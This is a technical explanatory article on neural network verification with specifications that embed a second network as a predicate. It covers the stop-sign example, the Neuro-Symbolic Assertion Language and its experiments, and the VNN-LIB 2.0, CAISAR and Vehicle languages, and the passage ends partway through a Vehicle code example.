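# Specifications that contain neural networks: logical properties with neural predicates and how they are verified

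## What does it mean to put a neural network inside a specification?

In neural network verification, researchers try to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a chosen set, whereas testing covers only a sample. Such a proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what "correctly" means, written in a logic that a program can check. If an engineer only wants a network's answer to stay the same under small changes to its input, the specification takes one line. It is much harder to write when the requirement mentions objects in the world, because a camera delivers pixels and a formula over pixels has no symbol for "pedestrian" or "stop sign". One response is to train a second network to recognise the object and use its output in the specification alongside the ordinary inequalities.

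### The stop-sign property

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) explains the idea with a self-driving car. A network takes the picture from the front camera and outputs one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. The car must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in front of it.

Suppose an engineer tries to write "this image shows a stop sign" as a formula over the input. A grey image of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 256 numbers, so the formula can only set conditions on those numbers, such as pixel 40 being above 0.7 or pixel 41 being darker than pixel 57. It would have to be true of every image that shows a stop sign and false of all others, whatever the sign's distance, tilt and lighting. Different pixels matter when the sign moves a little, so the formula needs further clauses for each position, size and angle. Xie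 and colleagues consider writing such a formula extremely difficult, if not impossible. They add that anyone who had it could run it as a stop-sign detector and would not need machine learning. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes the same point about telling dogs from cats.

An "if ... then" property causes no trouble when its condition can be written as ranges on the network's inputs. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. It has five inputs, which measure distance, angles and speeds relative to another aircraft, and it outputs one of five advisories. One of its properties is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes how this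 translates into intervals on the five inputs, with "directly ahead" becoming a range of angles, and a constraint on the output. The condition "a stop sign in view" can't be translated this way, because it doesn't correspond to a range of values for any pixel.

An earlier proposal was to specify the behavior of the whole vehicle rather than its perception module. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked how anyone could specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and suggested requiring instead that the vehicle keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This specification mentions no learned component, but proving it requires a model of the vehicle's surroundings, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubt that anyone can even list all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic.

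In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) then surveyed the properties that researchers had asked of networks, including robustness, fairness, monotonicity and temporal requirements. They repeated that a formal specification of a task that mimics human perception is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. None of their classes of property places a second network inside the formula. Xie and colleagues introduced specifications that do so four years later.

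In their version f is the controller and g is a second network, trained for the single task of recognising stop signs, with the output "yes" or "no". The property is now short:

for every image x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

Any description of a stop sign is in the weights of g, not in this line. The controller f is the checked network, whose behaviour is in question, and g is a specification network. The statement "g(x) = yes" is a neural predicate, a true-or-false statement whose value a network computes. Usually the network outputs a number and the predicate compares it with a threshold, as in g(x) ≥ 0.5. The "if" part of the property is its antecedent and the "then" part is its consequent.

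This moves the problem to g, since nobody has a formula for what g ought to recognise either. A proof of the property shows that f brakes wherever g outputs yes. It applies to actual stop signs only as far as g identifies them correctly. The hope is that g is easier to get right, because it has one narrow task and its developers can test it on that task alone. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on a different dataset from f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks as references.

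### Networks as functions and proofs as searches

To a verifier, a network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, it is a chain of layers, f = fₙ ∘ ... ∘ f₁. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a vector and applies a simple activation function σ:

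zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

Most verification methods assume the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network that uses only ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space can be divided into regions on which the output is a linear expression in the inputs.

Bollig gives a ReLU network small enough to understand by reading it. The expression ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) computes exactly the larger of any two numbers. He then keeps the structure but changes the weights, and the new network outputs 3.049 on the input (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). These outputs suggest that the network approximates the maximum, but testing even three million inputs would not show how large its error can be on the others.

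A verifier addresses the question for all inputs at once. Liu and colleagues write the claim as

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y,

where X is the input region, the set of inputs over which the property must hold, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Tools usually turn the claim round and search for a violation. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state the verification query in this form: is there an x in X whose output lies outside Y? If there is, that x is a counterexample and the property is false. If the tool shows that no such x exists, it has proved the property. For the car, the query is whether some image makes g output yes while f outputs anything other than decelerate.

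Fast attack methods, which push an input step by step towards a wrong output, are good at finding counterexamples. But an attack that finds none doesn't prove that the property holds, because a proof must also rule out the inputs the attack didn't try.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every query it accepts, given enough time. Definitions of completeness vary somewhat. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it proves every true property. By that definition, an attack that answers "true" whenever it finds no violation is complete but not sound. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the solver never answer "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real.

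Sound but incomplete methods are common because they need less computation. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) separates constraint-based techniques, also called complete in the literature, from abstraction-based ones. The former solve a system of constraints, while the latter run the network on an infinite set of inputs at once and give approximate results. Bollig's maximum network illustrates the approximation. Let x1 and x2 range over the interval from 0 to 1. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second also lies between 0 and 1, and the third is always 0. Adding these ranges gives an output between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the first two ReLUs cannot both reach 1 on the same input and the true maximum is 1. A verifier with only this bound can prove that the output stays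 below 3, but it returns "unknown" for the equally true claim that the output stays below 1.5.

Verification researchers treat an unsound answer as far worse than no answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that tools in the competition earned 10 points for a correct result and none for "unknown", and lost 150 for an incorrect result.

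Whether a property needs a specification network depends on its input region. A local region contains the inputs close to one fixed input, for example all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 0.01 in every pixel. A global property covers all inputs. If the region surrounds a photograph of a stop sign, the engineer often needs no detector, because a person has already looked at the photograph and decided that the antecedent is true. The property then reduces to "f brakes on everything near this photograph", which is ordinary robustness. The specification network becomes necessary when the region contains some images with stop signs and some without, especially when the region is the whole input space.

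Most lists of 256 numbers look like noise, so a search over a global region tends to return counterexamples that no camera would record. The inputs that matter are those the network will receive in use, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the data manifold. In most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition, so engineers usually substitute small regions around the training examples, which makes the properties local again.

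### Three roles for a specification network

The stop-sign detector is one of at least three ways to use a second network in a property. Xie and colleagues, who created the first formal language for such properties, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, tested an example of each.

As a detector, g appears in the antecedent and determines when the requirement applies. The test case is a simplified variant of the stop-sign property, which requires the checked network f to output class c whenever g detects c. f sorts images into classes of traffic signs or handwritten digits, while g only detects whether an image belongs to the one class c.

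A specification network can also model which inputs count, and so take the place of the missing definition of the data manifold. Here g is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. It reproduces images like its training data fairly well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the distance d between an image and its reproduction works as a test of plausibility:

if d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε, then P(x, f(x)).

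P is the property the engineer originally wanted to verify. In the experiments, it was that f classifies with high confidence. This g is also in the antecedent, but its predicate keeps noise out of the search and is unrelated to signs or braking. Any counterexample therefore resembles real data, at least by the autoencoder's measure.

In the remaining role, g is a reference for the right output. The property has no antecedent. It requires that d(f(x), g(x)) ≤ ε for every x, which means that the two networks, which may have different architectures, compute the same function up to an error of ε. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of property equivalence and also list a weaker version that compares only the predicted classes. Equivalence properties would suit an engineer who has replaced a large network with a smaller one and already trusts the large one.

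A mistake in g can make the specification too weak or too strict. If a detector misses a stop sign, the requirement doesn't apply to that image, and f may do anything on it. The same happens when an autoencoder rejects a realistic photograph. If the detector mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, f must brake for the balloon or fail the check. A faulty reference network lets a faulty f pass if both are wrong in the same way.

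One formula can also combine roles. The engineer can require that f brakes on every image that an autoencoder h reproduces well and on which a detector g outputs yes. This query involves three networks. The standard query language, VNN-LIB, allowed only one until *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) set out a version that allows several.

### A property small enough to prove by hand

Image networks have far too many weights to follow on paper, but the logic of the stop-sign property survives in a toy version with two inputs. Let x1 and x2 be numbers between 0 and 1, say the brightness of two pixels. The detector and the controller are

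g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which fires when g(x) ≥ 0.5,

f(x) = ReLU(x1 − 0.2) + ReLU(x2 − 0.2), which brakes when f(x) ≥ 1.

The property is that the controller brakes whenever the detector fires: for all x1 and x2 in [0, 1], if g(x) ≥ 0.5 then f(x) ≥ 1.

| x1 | x2 | g(x) | Detector fires | f(x) | Controller brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.45 | no | 1.05 | yes |
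| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 1.1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1.6 | yes |

The second row does not violate the property, because the property places no requirement on inputs where the detector's output is below its threshold. A counterexample would have "yes" in the fourth column and "no" in the last.

No such input exists, and the proof takes two steps. Suppose the detector fires, so that g(x) ≥ 0.5. Since g(x) is then positive, its ReLU has left its argument unchanged, which means that x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0.5 and hence x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5. Now turn to the controller. ReLU(z) is never smaller than z, so

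f(x) ≥ (x1 − 0.2) + (x2 − 0.2) = x1 + x2 − 0.4 ≥ 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1.

That is above 1, so the controller brakes. The bound is tight because f(x) is exactly 1.1 at (1, 0.5), where the detector only just fires.

The property holds for the two networks together, not for either one alone. The claim that f brakes on the whole square is false, since f does not brake at (0, 0). The antecedent restricts the claim to the corner of the square where x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, a triangle that covers one eighth of the area. Changing the detector's threshold can also make the property false, even if f stays the same. If the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the input (0.65, 0.65) becomes a counterexample, because g(x) is 0.3, so the detector fires, while f(x) is only 0.9. For a general threshold t, the same calculation gives f(x) ≥ t + 0.6 wherever the detector fires, so the property holds for every t ≥ 0.4. Above t =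 1 it holds only vacuously, because g(x) never exceeds 1 on the square and the antecedent is therefore never true.

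## How does the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language work, and what did its tests find?

The toy property fits on one line because it has only two networks and both take the same two numbers as input. With more networks and inputs, an engineer needs a fixed notation for stating which network takes which inputs and which conditions must hold, and the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL) provides one. Xie and colleagues modelled it on Hoare logic, a notation from 1969 in which a programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs.

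### The form of a property

A NESAL property consists of a precondition, a list of network assignments and a postcondition:

{φpre(x₁, ..., xₙ)} y₁ ← h₁(x₁) ∧ ... ∧ yₙ ← hₙ(xₙ) {φpost(x₁, ..., xₙ, y₁, ..., yₙ)}

Each h is either the checked network f or one of the specification networks. The assignment y₁ ← h₁(x₁) stores the output of h₁ on input x₁ in the variable y₁. The precondition constrains only the inputs, while the postcondition can constrain both inputs and outputs. The property holds if, whenever the inputs satisfy the precondition, the inputs and the outputs computed from them together satisfy the postcondition.

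The stop-sign property becomes

{x₁ = x₂} y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂) {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

Without the precondition x₁ = x₂, the property would be useless. A solver could give g a photograph of a stop sign and f a photograph of an empty road, then report a violation because f did not brake. The precondition ensures that both networks receive the same image. An engineer can get the same effect by using a single variable x in both assignments and leaving the precondition as "true", which is how Xie and colleagues wrote the properties they tested.

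The detector appears in the postcondition, even though "g outputs yes" is the antecedent, or "if" part, of the requirement. A NESAL precondition can't refer to any network's output, so neural predicates always belong in the postcondition.

A network may occur more than once. Ordinary robustness around a fixed input x* uses f twice and needs no specification network:

{d(x*, x) ≤ ε} y* ← f(x*) ∧ y ← f(x) {y* = y}

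Fairness can be specified in the same way. The precondition selects pairs of inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex, the postcondition requires equal outputs, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs. The new language can therefore express the older properties as special cases.

NESAL is the quantifier-free part of first-order logic over the real numbers. An engineer can compare arithmetic expressions and join the comparisons with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", but can't write "there is". In effect, a single "for all" in front of the formula covers every variable, so NESAL can't express "for every photograph of the sign there is a brightness at which f brakes". The distance d must also be expressible in this logic. In their tests, Xie and colleagues measured distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate, which turns d(x, y) ≤ ε into two linear inequalities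 per pixel.

### When the property counts as proved

To check a property, the verifier first replaces each assignment by arithmetic constraints that describe the network neuron by neuron. The result is the formula

ψ = (φpre ∧ φassign) → φpost,

where φassign stands for the constraints from all the networks. The property holds exactly when ψ is true for all values of its variables. As in any verification query, the solver receives the negation:

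¬ψ = φpre ∧ φassign ∧ ¬φpost.

The property holds if ¬ψ is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make it true.

In the extended version of their paper, Xie and colleagues state this result as a theorem, but they write that f satisfies the property if and only if ¬ψ is "satisfiable", when the word should be "unsatisfiable". As written, the theorem would declare a property proved whenever a counterexample exists. In the toy example from the previous section, with the detector's threshold at 0.3, the input (0.65, 0.65) makes ¬ψ true, so ¬ψ is satisfiable even though the property is false. The slip doesn't affect the method, because the same paper states the condition correctly in its background section and in the parenthesis that follows the wrong word. The conference version omits the theorem and refers readers to the extended version for the reduction.

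### Where specification networks come from

Writing such a property requires a g. Besides reference networks from regulators or certification bodies, Xie and colleagues suggest two sources. Engineers can train g themselves, following the advice to use different data and a different architecture, and preferably different hyperparameters (settings of the training procedure) too. Or they can take g from a public repository, as researchers already do with standard datasets. To start such a repository, Xie and colleagues put the specification networks from their experiments on GitHub.

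They describe all three as "conceivable", but the paper gives no procedure for deciding whether a given g is good enough. In appliedAI's summary of the paper, a reader outside the project calls defining, training and verifying these networks a challenge in its own right, and wonders whether g could be trained jointly with f, as generative adversarial networks train a generator and a discriminator together. Joint training would make specification networks easier to obtain, but it would also remove the independence that Xie and colleagues ask for, since two networks that learn from each other can easily learn the same mistake.

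### The three tested properties

In each of the three tested properties, g has one of the roles from the previous section and f is an image classifier. The classifier outputs y₁, a list of scores with one per class, and argmax(y₁) is the class with the highest score.

P1 uses g as a detector. The authors describe it as "if the input image is of class c, then f outputs c", and write

{true} y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x) {y₂ = 1 → argmax(y₁) = c}

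The detector outputs 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", and the formula never mentions the true class of the image.

P2 uses g as an autoencoder that filters the inputs:

{true} y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x) {(d(y₂, x) ≤ ε ∧ argmax(y₁) = c) → conf > δ}

The distance d(y₂, x) is the reconstruction error. If an image passes this filter and f assigns it to class c, f's confidence must exceed δ. With n classes and a score yⱼ for each class j, the confidence is

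conf = (n · y_c − Σ yⱼ) / n,

where the sum runs over all classes except c. Suppose a digit classifier gives class c a score of 8 and the other nine classes scores that add up to 30. Then conf = (80 − 30)/10 = 5, so the image passes with δ = 4 and fails with δ = 6.

P2 is weaker than the paper's paraphrase, that f must classify realistic inputs "correctly with high confidence". The condition argmax(y₁) = c refers to the class that f chose, and nothing in the property determines the right class, so a classifier that reads every 7 as a 1 with a high score satisfies it. The confidence measure is also unusual, since it depends mostly on the size of the top score and only a little on the gap to the runner-up. If f gives one digit 20, another 19.9 and the rest 0, conf is still about 18 even though the two classes are almost tied.

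P3 uses g as a reference:

{true} y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x) {d(y₁, y₂) ≤ ε}

The bound ε applies to each class score separately.

### How the tests were set up

The images came from two standard datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark has 39,209 training and 12,630 test images of 43 types of sign, of which Xie and colleagues used the first ten. To make the queries small enough for the solver, they shrank the digit images to 14 by 14 pixels for P2 and the traffic-sign images to 16 by 16 for all three properties. They left the digit images for P1 and P3 at 28 by 28.

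The networks were also small. All used ReLU activations, and "3 × 10" in the table means three hidden layers of ten neurons each.

| Property and dataset | Inputs | Hidden layers of f | Outputs of f | Hidden layers of g | Outputs of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, digits | 784 | 3 × 10 | 10 | 3 × 10 | 2 |
| P2, digits | 196 | 1 × 10 | 10 | 1 × 10 | 196 |
| P3, digits | 784 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 3 × 20 | 10 |
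| P1, signs | 256 | 3 × 12 | 43 | 3 × 5 | 2 |
| P2, signs | 256 | 1 × 10 | 43 | 1 × 10 | 256 |
| P3, signs | 256 | 3 × 35 | 43 | 3 × 35 | 43 |

The largest query, P3 on traffic signs, contains 210 hidden neurons across both networks, while the P2 queries contain only 20. The traffic-sign networks have 256 inputs, one per pixel, so they receive no colour information.

The table also shows that the experiments only partly follow the authors' own advice. P3 is meant for two networks with different architectures, but the tested pairs have identical layer sizes. In P1 on digits, f and g differ only in the number of outputs, and Xie and colleagues don't report training them on different images. They also give no accuracy for any of the networks, so a reader can't tell how well the detectors worked.

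The Neuro-Symbolic Verifier, a prototype solver for NESAL properties, is a modified version of Marabou, an established complete verifier for ReLU networks that at the time accepted only one network per query. The prototype extends Marabou's input language to several networks and NESAL properties, records which variables belong to which network, and can report counterexamples that include inputs to several networks. Marabou's core needed no substantial changes. The tests ran on a 1.8 GHz Intel Core i5 processor with 8 GB of memory, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per benchmark.

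The tests consisted of 220 verification tasks on each of two datasets, run five times with newly trained networks, for a total of 2,200. For each dataset, P1 had 10 tasks, one per class. P2 had 200, one for each combination of ten values of ε between 0.05 and 0.14 with the twenty whole-number values of δ from 1 to 20. P3 had 10, one for each of the same values of ε.

This total makes the experiment look broader than it is, because 2,000 of the tasks belong to P2 and many of them overlap. For a given pair of networks and class, any image with a reconstruction error below 0.05 on which f has a confidence of at most 1 violates P2 for the strictest filter and the lowest confidence bound. It also violates P2 for every larger ε and δ, so one such image refutes all 200 versions of the property. Likewise, two networks that differ by more than 0.14 on some input violate all ten versions of P3.

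### What the solver found

On the digits, the prototype ran out of time on one P1 benchmark and found a counterexample in every other case. On the traffic signs, it proved P1 for all the networks and found counterexamples to P2 and P3 in every case.

The positive answers all come from P1 on traffic signs, which accounts for 50 of the 2,200 tasks (ten classes, five repetitions). Xie and colleagues believe that the detectors never fired on the low-resolution images and that P1 therefore held vacuously. If they are right, the solver never proved a requirement that f actually had to meet in these experiments.

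The paper attributes the many counterexamples to the networks' training, which included no step to make them satisfy the properties. P3 was almost certain to fail because its precondition, "true", does not limit the input at all, not even to valid pixel values. Two separately trained networks would have to agree on all scores to within 0.14 on every input, including pure noise. A realistic equivalence check would compare a network with a compressed copy of it and restrict the inputs.

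The P1 counterexamples on digits are also hard to interpret. Each is an input on which g outputs 1 and f scores another class highest. Either network may be wrong, and because P1 has no autoencoder, the input need not resemble a digit. Xie and colleagues show none of these images. The results therefore show only that f and g disagree somewhere among all possible lists of 784 numbers, not that f misclassifies handwritten digits.

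The experiment is more convincing as a demonstration that the method works. A standard solver, modified only around its core, accepted queries containing two networks and settled all but one of the benchmarks within half an hour each on modest hardware. Xie and colleagues write that they were not interested in absolute performance or in how the prototype scales to huge networks. According to the appliedAI summary, the formula grows in proportion to the size of the networks, so the method can handle only rather small ones.

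### Counterexamples with and without the autoencoder

The authors' second claim is that specification networks make counterexamples more useful. To test it, they removed the autoencoder from P2 and kept the rest:

{true} y₁ ← f(x) {argmax(y₁) = c → conf > δ}

This is a conventional global property of a single network, so the authors could check it with the original Marabou, on the same digit classifiers. The counterexamples mostly looked like random noise, and they could not find one that resembled an image from the dataset. They describe two counterexamples to the full P2 as substantially more meaningful and intuitive.

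The difference is plausible, since the filter should exclude most noise, but the evidence is weak. The comparison rests on a few pictures, which the extended version calls "selected results". Xie and colleagues don't report what share of the P2 counterexamples looked like digits, and they asked no independent viewers to judge the images. They also don't say which ε produced the two images they show, although a filter at 0.14 lets through much more than one at 0.05.

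Every counterexample to P2 is also a counterexample to the version without the autoencoder, because that version makes the same demand on more inputs. The original Marabou could therefore have returned the realistic images too. It returned noise because a solver stops at the first violation it finds, and nearly all of the search space is noise. The autoencoder helps an engineer debug the classifier f by steering the search away from faults that nobody would care about, but it doesn't reveal new ones. It may also draw the line between realistic and unrealistic inputs in the wrong place, a problem that also arises with other networks that model the input.

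### Later work

Little follow-up work appears to have been published. Xie and colleagues suggested further research on several topics, including properties of hardware and software that involve perception, testing methods, and new verification algorithms for several networks at once. Neider, one of the three original authors, also co-wrote a 2026 agenda paper with Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues on cars, drones and robots with learned components. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, they briefly cite the 2022 framework as one way to state properties that connect neural outputs with the symbolic descriptions that other parts of a system use.

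The closest experiment, done by a different group without NESAL, is in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025). It used real driving footage to check a property much like the stop-sign one, that the vehicle brakes if there is a red light or a car in front. From the same dashcam image, one network detects the red light and the car, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. Each network has six layers and takes a colour image of 240 by 320 pixels as input, or 230,400 numbers, compared with at most 784 in the 2022 tests.

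They replaced the yes-or-no predicates with probabilities. Since the vehicle either brakes or accelerates, the requirement is met with probability

p(brake) + p(accelerate) · (1 − p(red light)) · (1 − p(car in front)).

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, this gives 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.724. An image counts as robust if the value stays above 0.5 for all changes of up to ε per pixel. The property is therefore local, so the search stays too close to a real photograph to return noise.

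Manginas and colleagues attached this formula to the outputs of the two networks and passed the combined network to a verifier that propagates intervals, the same technique that gave a loose bound for Bollig's maximum network. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image. They did not run the 2022 prototype for comparison, but they timed Marabou on verifying the robustness of a single digit classifier with two convolutional layers, which took 314 seconds per image on average. From this they argue that approaches built on solvers like Marabou, including that of Xie and colleagues, cannot scale to large images and networks.

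In exchange for this speed, the verifier could prove less. It certified 96.82% of the test images at ε = 0.00001, 82.64% at 0.0001, and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, far too small to see. The networks may still satisfy the property under such changes, because interval propagation is an incomplete method and can fail to prove properties that hold. But nobody has yet used this method to show that a property of this kind holds on road images under perturbations of a practical size.

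## Which specification languages let one property refer to several networks?

Apart from the 2022 prototype, no verifier appears to read NESAL, and Cordeiro and colleagues even list it as a language without an implementation. To check the stop-sign property with an established verifier, an engineer has to write it in another language, which for most tools is VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues proposed VNN-LIB in *Standardization of Neural Networks Verification* (2023) because, without a common standard, it was hard to use tools across different applications, reproduce results and share benchmarks. A query needs a VNN-LIB file that states the conditions and a second file that holds the trained network in ONNX, the format that most verifiers read.

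### One network per query in version 1.0

In VNN-LIB 1.0, the names X0, X1 and so on always refer to the numbers in the network's input, and Y0, Y1 and so on to the numbers in its output. The line `(assert (<= Y0 Y1))` requires the first number in the output to be no larger than the second. This convention works only for a single network with one input and one output. The stop-sign property refers to the outputs of both f and g, but version 1.0 has no names for a second network's output.

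Engineers worked around this by putting everything the property refers to into one ONNX file before verification. In an example that Ladner and colleagues describe from the 2026 competition, a generator network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from that image. The property requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance, so the discriminator is in effect a specification network. The benchmark's proposers joined the two into a single network that takes the requested distance and four noise values as inputs. In another benchmark, the property compares a network's output with a linear expression in its inputs. Its proposers had to add a connection that carries the inputs through to the output layer, so that a VNN-LIB formula could refer to both there.

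Roy and colleagues object to merging for two reasons. If the same network occurs twice in the merged file, the solver can't apply what it derives about one copy to the other. The car also runs the original files, so the proof is about a file that isn't in use.

Version 1.0 had other faults that also affect queries about a single network. It had no formal grammar, so each team of tool developers wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different dialects. It had no numeric types, so a query did not specify whether the solver should use real numbers or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. It also had no formal semantics, which would define mathematically what a query means, so nobody could prove that a solver checked the right property. Queries were also long. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness property for a classifier with 792 inputs takes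 one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

### The stop-sign query in VNN-LIB 2.0

Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers of version 2.0, asked for comments on it in July 2025 and announced its release that December on vnn-list, the field's mailing list. After a line with the version number, a query declares its networks and then lists its assertions. The toy property from the first section, with a two-pixel image, looks like this:

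```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network g
  (declare-input  U float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1,1]))

; brightness lies between 0 and 1
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))

; both networks receive the same image
(assert (== X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))

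; the detector fires, but the controller does not brake
(assert (>= V[0,0] 0.5))
(assert (<  Y[0,0] 1.0))
```

Each declaration names the network and lists its inputs and outputs with their numeric type and shape. The user pairs the names f and g with ONNX files only when starting the solver, so the same query still works after someone retrains or re-exports a network.

The two equality assertions express NESAL's precondition x₁ = x₂. The query needs one equality for every pixel, because an assertion can only compare single numbers, not whole images. For the 16-by-16-pixel traffic signs, it would need 256 equalities and 512 bounds. For the dashcam images that Manginas and colleagues used, it would need 230,400 equalities, so in practice a program has to generate the file.

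As in any verification query, the last two assertions describe a violation of the requirement. The grammar has "and" and "or" but neither "not" nor "implies", so the engineer has to negate the property by hand. For example, "the controller does not brake" has to be written as Y < 1, the negation of the braking condition Y ≥ 1.

This takes more care with the original controller, which scores four commands and carries out the one with the highest score. If "decelerate" is the last of the four, it fails to win whenever another command scores at least as high:

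```
(assert (or (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,3])
            (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,3])
            (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,3])))
```

The requirement was that decelerate score higher than left, right and accelerate. Its negation is that left, right or accelerate scores at least as high as decelerate. If an engineer mistakenly writes "and" instead of "or" in the negation, the solver looks only for images on which all three other commands score at least as high as decelerate. It can then report that none exist even though the network would make the car accelerate past a stop sign.

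Two rules in the standard make independently built specification networks harder to use. Both sides of a comparison must have the same numeric type, and the standard doesn't currently allow conversions. If f takes 32-bit floating-point pixels and g is a compressed detector that takes 8-bit integers, the engineer can't equate their inputs. A solver should also reject the query if the ONNX files use different operator sets, which are numbered versions of ONNX's list of operations. A detector from a certification body could easily come from a different toolchain than the controller, and the engineer would then have to convert the detector first. Roy and colleagues report ongoing discussions about relaxing this second rule.

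### Copies, hidden layers and the meaning of a query

Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Monotonicity, for example, requires that a larger input never gives a smaller output. To express such a property, the engineer declares the network twice and adds `(equal-to f)` to the second declaration. Both declarations must then refer to the same file, even if another file computes the same function. The statement `(isomorphic-to f)` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Their input and output shapes must match, but their numeric types may differ. Both statements let the solver reuse results, such as bounds on a variable, from one network for the other. According to Roy and colleagues, this makes verification drastically more efficient, but they give no measurements. A stop-sign detector and a controller normally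 differ in structure, so the stop-sign query can use neither statement.

With `declare-hidden`, a query can also refer to values inside a network. The engineer identifies an intermediate result by its name in the ONNX file and can then constrain it like an output. A predicate could therefore test a network's internal encoding of an image as well as its final scores.

In the formal semantics, the values of the declared inputs determine all the hidden values and outputs. The query is satisfiable if some choice of input values makes every assertion true.

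This definition depends on knowing which function an ONNX file computes, but ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation explains the convolution operator in a single sentence. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any network format has to supply, including the function that each file computes and the meaning of comparisons such as ≤ for each numeric type. When a new version of ONNX appears, only the network theory has to change. Roy and colleagues also formalised the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts are consistent.

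An engineer can also declare every variable as `real`, which explicitly allows the solver to treat the networks as functions on the real numbers, even though the car will run them with rounding. Many existing solvers already treat networks this way without such a declaration.

### Networks as functions in CAISAR and Vehicle

VNN-LIB 2.0 is still a language for solvers, and two research groups have built more readable languages on top of existing verifiers. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, extend WhyML, the specification language of a long-established program verifier called Why3. A network in CAISAR is a function, and the operator `@@` applies it to an input. Modelled on one of their two-network examples, the toy property becomes

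```
goal brake_at_stop_sign:
  let f = Model.read_model "controller.onnx" in
  let g = Model.read_model "detector.onnx" in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 2 ->
    (forall i. 0 <= i < Vector.length x -> 0.0 .<= x[i] .<= 1.0) ->
    (g @@ x)[0] .>= 0.5 ->
    (f @@ x)[0] .>= 1.0
```

The arrow means "implies", and the dots mark operations on floating-point numbers. The engineer states the requirement, and CAISAR negates it to produce the query. As in NESAL, both networks receive the same image because they share the variable `x`, and the specification stays the same length for larger images. To feed one network's output to another, the engineer nests the applications, as in `g @@ (f @@ x)`.

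CAISAR can pass a property to nine verification tools. Most of them accept only a single network, so CAISAR first combines the networks and any arithmetic between them into one new ONNX file. The tools can't always settle the resulting property. In one test, Alberti and colleagues fed the output of one network into another and required the final classification to stay the same under small changes to the input. The Python version of Marabou reported the property as invalid, while two other verifiers ran out of time after an hour. In another test, they asked whether two networks with five inputs always agree to within 0.125, and every verifier timed out.

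Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, present a functional language with a strict type system. The compiler knows the size of every image and vector and rejects a property that applies a network to an input of the wrong size. In Vehicle the toy property is

```
type Image = Tensor Rat [2]

@network
f : Image -> Tensor Rat [1]

@network
g : Image -> Tensor Rat [1]

validImage : Image -> Bool
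validImage x = forall i . 0 <= x ! i <= 1

@property
brakes : Bool
brakes = forall x . validImage x and g x ! 0 >= 0.5
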